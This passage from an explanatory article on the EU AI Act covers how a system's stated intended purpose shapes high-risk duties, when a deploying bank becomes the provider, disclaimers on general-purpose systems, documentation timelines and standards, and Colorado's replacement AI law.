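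A bank that ignored the restriction would breach Article 26. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a bank with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two, so a vendor with a turnover of €20 million could be fined up to €600,000.

### When the bank becomes the provider

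Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a customer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, makes a "substantial modification" to it, or changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

The rule on changing the purpose doesn't apply to a bank that extends the credit model to the self-employed, because the model was high-risk from the start. The bank becomes the provider only if it has made a substantial modification. This is a change that the original provider did not foresee or plan in its conformity assessment, the check before sale that the system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also affect compliance with those requirements or modify the purpose that the original provider assessed.

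If the bank retrains the model on its own self-employed borrowers and adds fields for two years of profits, it has probably made such a change. If it starts scoring carpenters with the existing software, the answer is unclear, because one could argue that the purpose is now wider or that nothing in the system has changed. CERRE assumes that a move from one use listed in Annex III to another is substantial, but finds the law ambiguous when a company widens a purpose within a single listed use. Its example is a retailer that bought a system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs and then used it for every job it advertised.

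The careful bank may therefore have more duties than the careless one. The bank that retrains the model has to assess the new version, write its own technical file and instructions, and monitor the results. The bank that only ignores the label may remain a deployer, although it is breaking Article 26 and risks a fine. The Commission could help by stating that routinely using a system on an excluded group counts as modifying its purpose.

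Once a bank becomes the provider, the vendor is no longer the provider of that specific version but must help with its assessment. Since July 2026 the Act has specified that this help includes, where relevant, information about "known limitations and failure modes". A vendor that knew about the 9% default rate would therefore have to tell the bank. A provider can avoid the duty to help by clearly specifying that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one, but this exemption does not seem to cover a credit model that is already high-risk.

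The bank and the vendor could avoid much of this by planning ahead. If the vendor's first assessment covered extending the model to the self-employed, including the new fields and a test the model had to pass, a bank that followed that plan would probably not be making a substantial modification.

### Narrow wording as a way out

A provider might choose the description that suits it best, since so much depends on it. The maker of a tool that ranks job applicants could call it a "document organiser" to escape the high-risk duties. A provider that accepts those duties could still exclude every difficult case from the intended use, so that it can blame the customer when something goes wrong.

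A narrow purpose can also be honest. The lender in the credit example restricted its model because the model failed on the self-employed, and penalizing such restrictions would make documentation worse. A restriction should be judged by whether the provider acts as if it means it. A vendor that trains its sales staff to turn away banks with mostly self-employed customers, and adds an eligibility check to its software, plainly means the restriction, while one that features a self-employed carpenter in its product demonstration does not.

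The definition of intended purpose lets an authority use a company's own advertisements as evidence, which is the main defence against the "document organiser" label. Providers are kept from shifting blame mainly by their duty to address the risks of foreseeable misuse. A provider that knows loan officers will enter profits as salaries can't escape that duty by forbidding the practice.

Article 6(3) also contains a narrow exception, under which a provider may declare that a system with a listed purpose is not high-risk, for instance because it only does preparatory work for a human assessment. The provider must document this conclusion, and CERRE notes that an authority can overrule it. The exception doesn't cover systems that profile people, such as a model that scores individual borrowers. According to Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, a provider also can't avoid the high-risk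 classification by dividing one decision among several small models, because the draft guidelines treat the combination as one system.

The Act works least well for a product that is not high-risk and is carefully advertised. Foreseeable misuse increases the duties of a provider whose system is already high-risk, but it doesn't by itself make a system high-risk. Suppose a company sells a document organiser, advertises it accurately, expects that some customers will use it to rank applicants, and states that nobody may change it into a high-risk system. A small firm that then uses it to rank applicants may become the provider without realising it, and so take on the provider's duties despite knowing less about the software than the company does. The company doesn't have to help with the assessment.

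### Disclaimers on general-purpose systems

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, if a provider presents a general-purpose system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose "will be deemed to also encompass ...". This applies in particular when the system can perform such uses and people are likely to try them. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote them. Any limit must be clear, concrete and consistent across all materials.

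An exclusion that met this standard might appear in the manual, the terms and the sales pages of an office assistant:

> Do not use this assistant to score, rank or recommend people for jobs or credit. We designed it to decline such requests, but in our tests it answered 6% of them. For these decisions, use a system that its provider has assessed for that purpose.

The draft is a problem for companies that permit such uses under conditions. Anthropic's usage policy, for example, allows recommendations on credit and employment if a qualified person reviews them. Setting this condition is more careful than not addressing the use, but it doesn't exclude the use. On a literal reading of the draft, a general assistant sold on those terms could be high-risk.

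That would also change who has the duties. In CERRE's example, a company builds a recruiting tool on a general-purpose system that is not high-risk. Because this changes the system's purpose, the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system. If the original system already counted as high-risk, the rule on changed purposes would not apply, and the company might remain a deployer unless it had substantially modified the system.

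Everyday office use is harder to classify. CERRE describes HR staff who rank candidates themselves but have a general assistant summarise CVs or compare skills. It warns that a low threshold could turn many ordinary customers into providers, contrary to the Act's aim of proportionate rules. Companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in a higher threshold, gave support or input to the think tank's series, but the concern is reasonable. A summary that leaves out a candidate's best qualification can still determine who gets an interview, so the classification should depend on whether the staff also read the CVs.

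Agents make the intended purpose even harder to identify. An agent told to "fill the vacancy in accounts" might rank the applicants, even though neither the provider nor the customer chose that use. CERRE considers the current rule poorly suited to such cases and recommends further guidance. In the meantime, a provider could block the agent from ranking people unless the customer turns that function on, so that the use is at least a deliberate choice.

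The Commission's draft guidelines are a weak basis for long-term plans. Businesses could propose changes until 23 July, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), and even the final guidelines will not be binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission's approach is convincing when a product's advertisements show it ranking CVs, but less so when the provider merely failed to mention hiring, because the definition concerns what the provider intends and silence is poor evidence of that.

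### What providers of general-purpose models must document

The Act distinguishes a general-purpose model from the systems that companies build with it. Article 53 requires the model's provider to write two documents. One must cover how the provider trained and tested the model, and the authorities can request it. The other is for companies that want to build the model into their own systems, and must give them a good understanding of its capabilities and limitations.

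Both documents must list the model's intended tasks, the kinds of system that can include it, and the acceptable use policy. The form in the EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, lets a provider describe either its intended uses or the uses it restricts or prohibits. Prohibited uses are easier to list, but a company would not learn from that list, or from a usage policy, which uses the provider has tested.

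The duty also fails to cover some cases where warnings are most easily lost. The provider of a free, open-source model doesn't have to write either document unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on these duties give a model trained only to transcribe speech as an example of one that is not general-purpose, so a new version of Whisper would probably be exempt for that reason too. A hospital that buys a medical scribe has no right to the documents, which go to the company that built the scribe.

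A company that modifies a general-purpose model rarely takes over these duties. According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, the Commission's guidance says only certain modifications transfer them, and CERRE describes the test as a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A vendor that trains a model further on a few thousand medical notes would probably not meet that test. But if the resulting product were high-risk, the vendor would need its own instructions for use, and a written agreement would have to specify what information the model's provider supplies.

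### Dates and standards

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties, which were due to apply from 2 August. It did not change the list in Article 13.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Documentation duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission may fine those providers |
| 2 August 2027 | Documentation duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
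| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems with a purpose listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems that are, or are built into, regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The instructions that would bind the bank in Lisbon are therefore not compulsory yet. Some may never be, because a system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption covers a type of system rather than each copy, so if the vendor sells its credit model to one bank in November 2027, it can sell the unchanged model to others in 2029 without meeting the high-risk requirements. The vendor would also have a reason to delay improvements, such as adding fields for business accounts. Credit models need regular retraining,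 which may eventually bring many of them under the Act, but routine retraining does not necessarily count as a significant change.

The rules for products also vary more than the table shows. The Commission may limit some of the Act's duties, including those in Article 13, where product law already gives equal or better protection, and it must specify those cases by 2 August 2027. The Act leaves cars mostly to vehicle law, so Article 13 will not determine what a manual must include about a driving system's limits.

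Late standards were one of the legislators' main reasons for the delay. Once the EU has published the reference to a technical standard written by its standards bodies, a provider that follows the standard can presume that it meets the corresponding requirement. A draft standard on quality management went out for public comment in October 2025, but in July 2026 the EU still described the standards and the national authorities needed to enforce the Act as delayed. The Commission must also issue guidelines on the high-risk requirements and on Articles 25 and 26, which could settle the question about the bank.

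Standards matter for statements of limits because Article 13 requires accuracy figures without specifying a measure. A vendor could report only an AUC, which shows how well a credit model ranks borrowers but not whether it underestimates the risk of a whole group. Comparing the group's predicted and observed defaults would show this. For a listed purpose such as credit scoring, the provider carries out its own assessment, so no outside body checks its choice of measure before sale. Until a standard specifies the measure, a bank should ask in its contract for both the AUC and the default comparison.

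### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado passed a similar but shorter law in 2024. It would have required developers of high-risk systems to give deployers a general statement of foreseeable uses and of known harmful or inappropriate uses. Developers would therefore have had an explicit duty to list out-of-scope uses, which Article 13 does not quite impose.

The law never took effect. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which applies from 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about consumers. It drops the duty of reasonable care and the annual impact assessments but keeps duties on transparency, disclosure and record-keeping, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces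 Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

Colorado's new law also limits a developer's liability to uses that the developer intended, marketed or contracted for, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. As in the EU, a vendor that advertised its credit model for carpenters could not rely on a manual that excluded them. But if its advertising and contracts matched the manual, the vendor would apparently not be liable when a bank scored carpenters anyway, even if the vendor had expected this. That gives developers a strong reason to state their limits clearly, but less reason than EU law does to build a check that enforces them.
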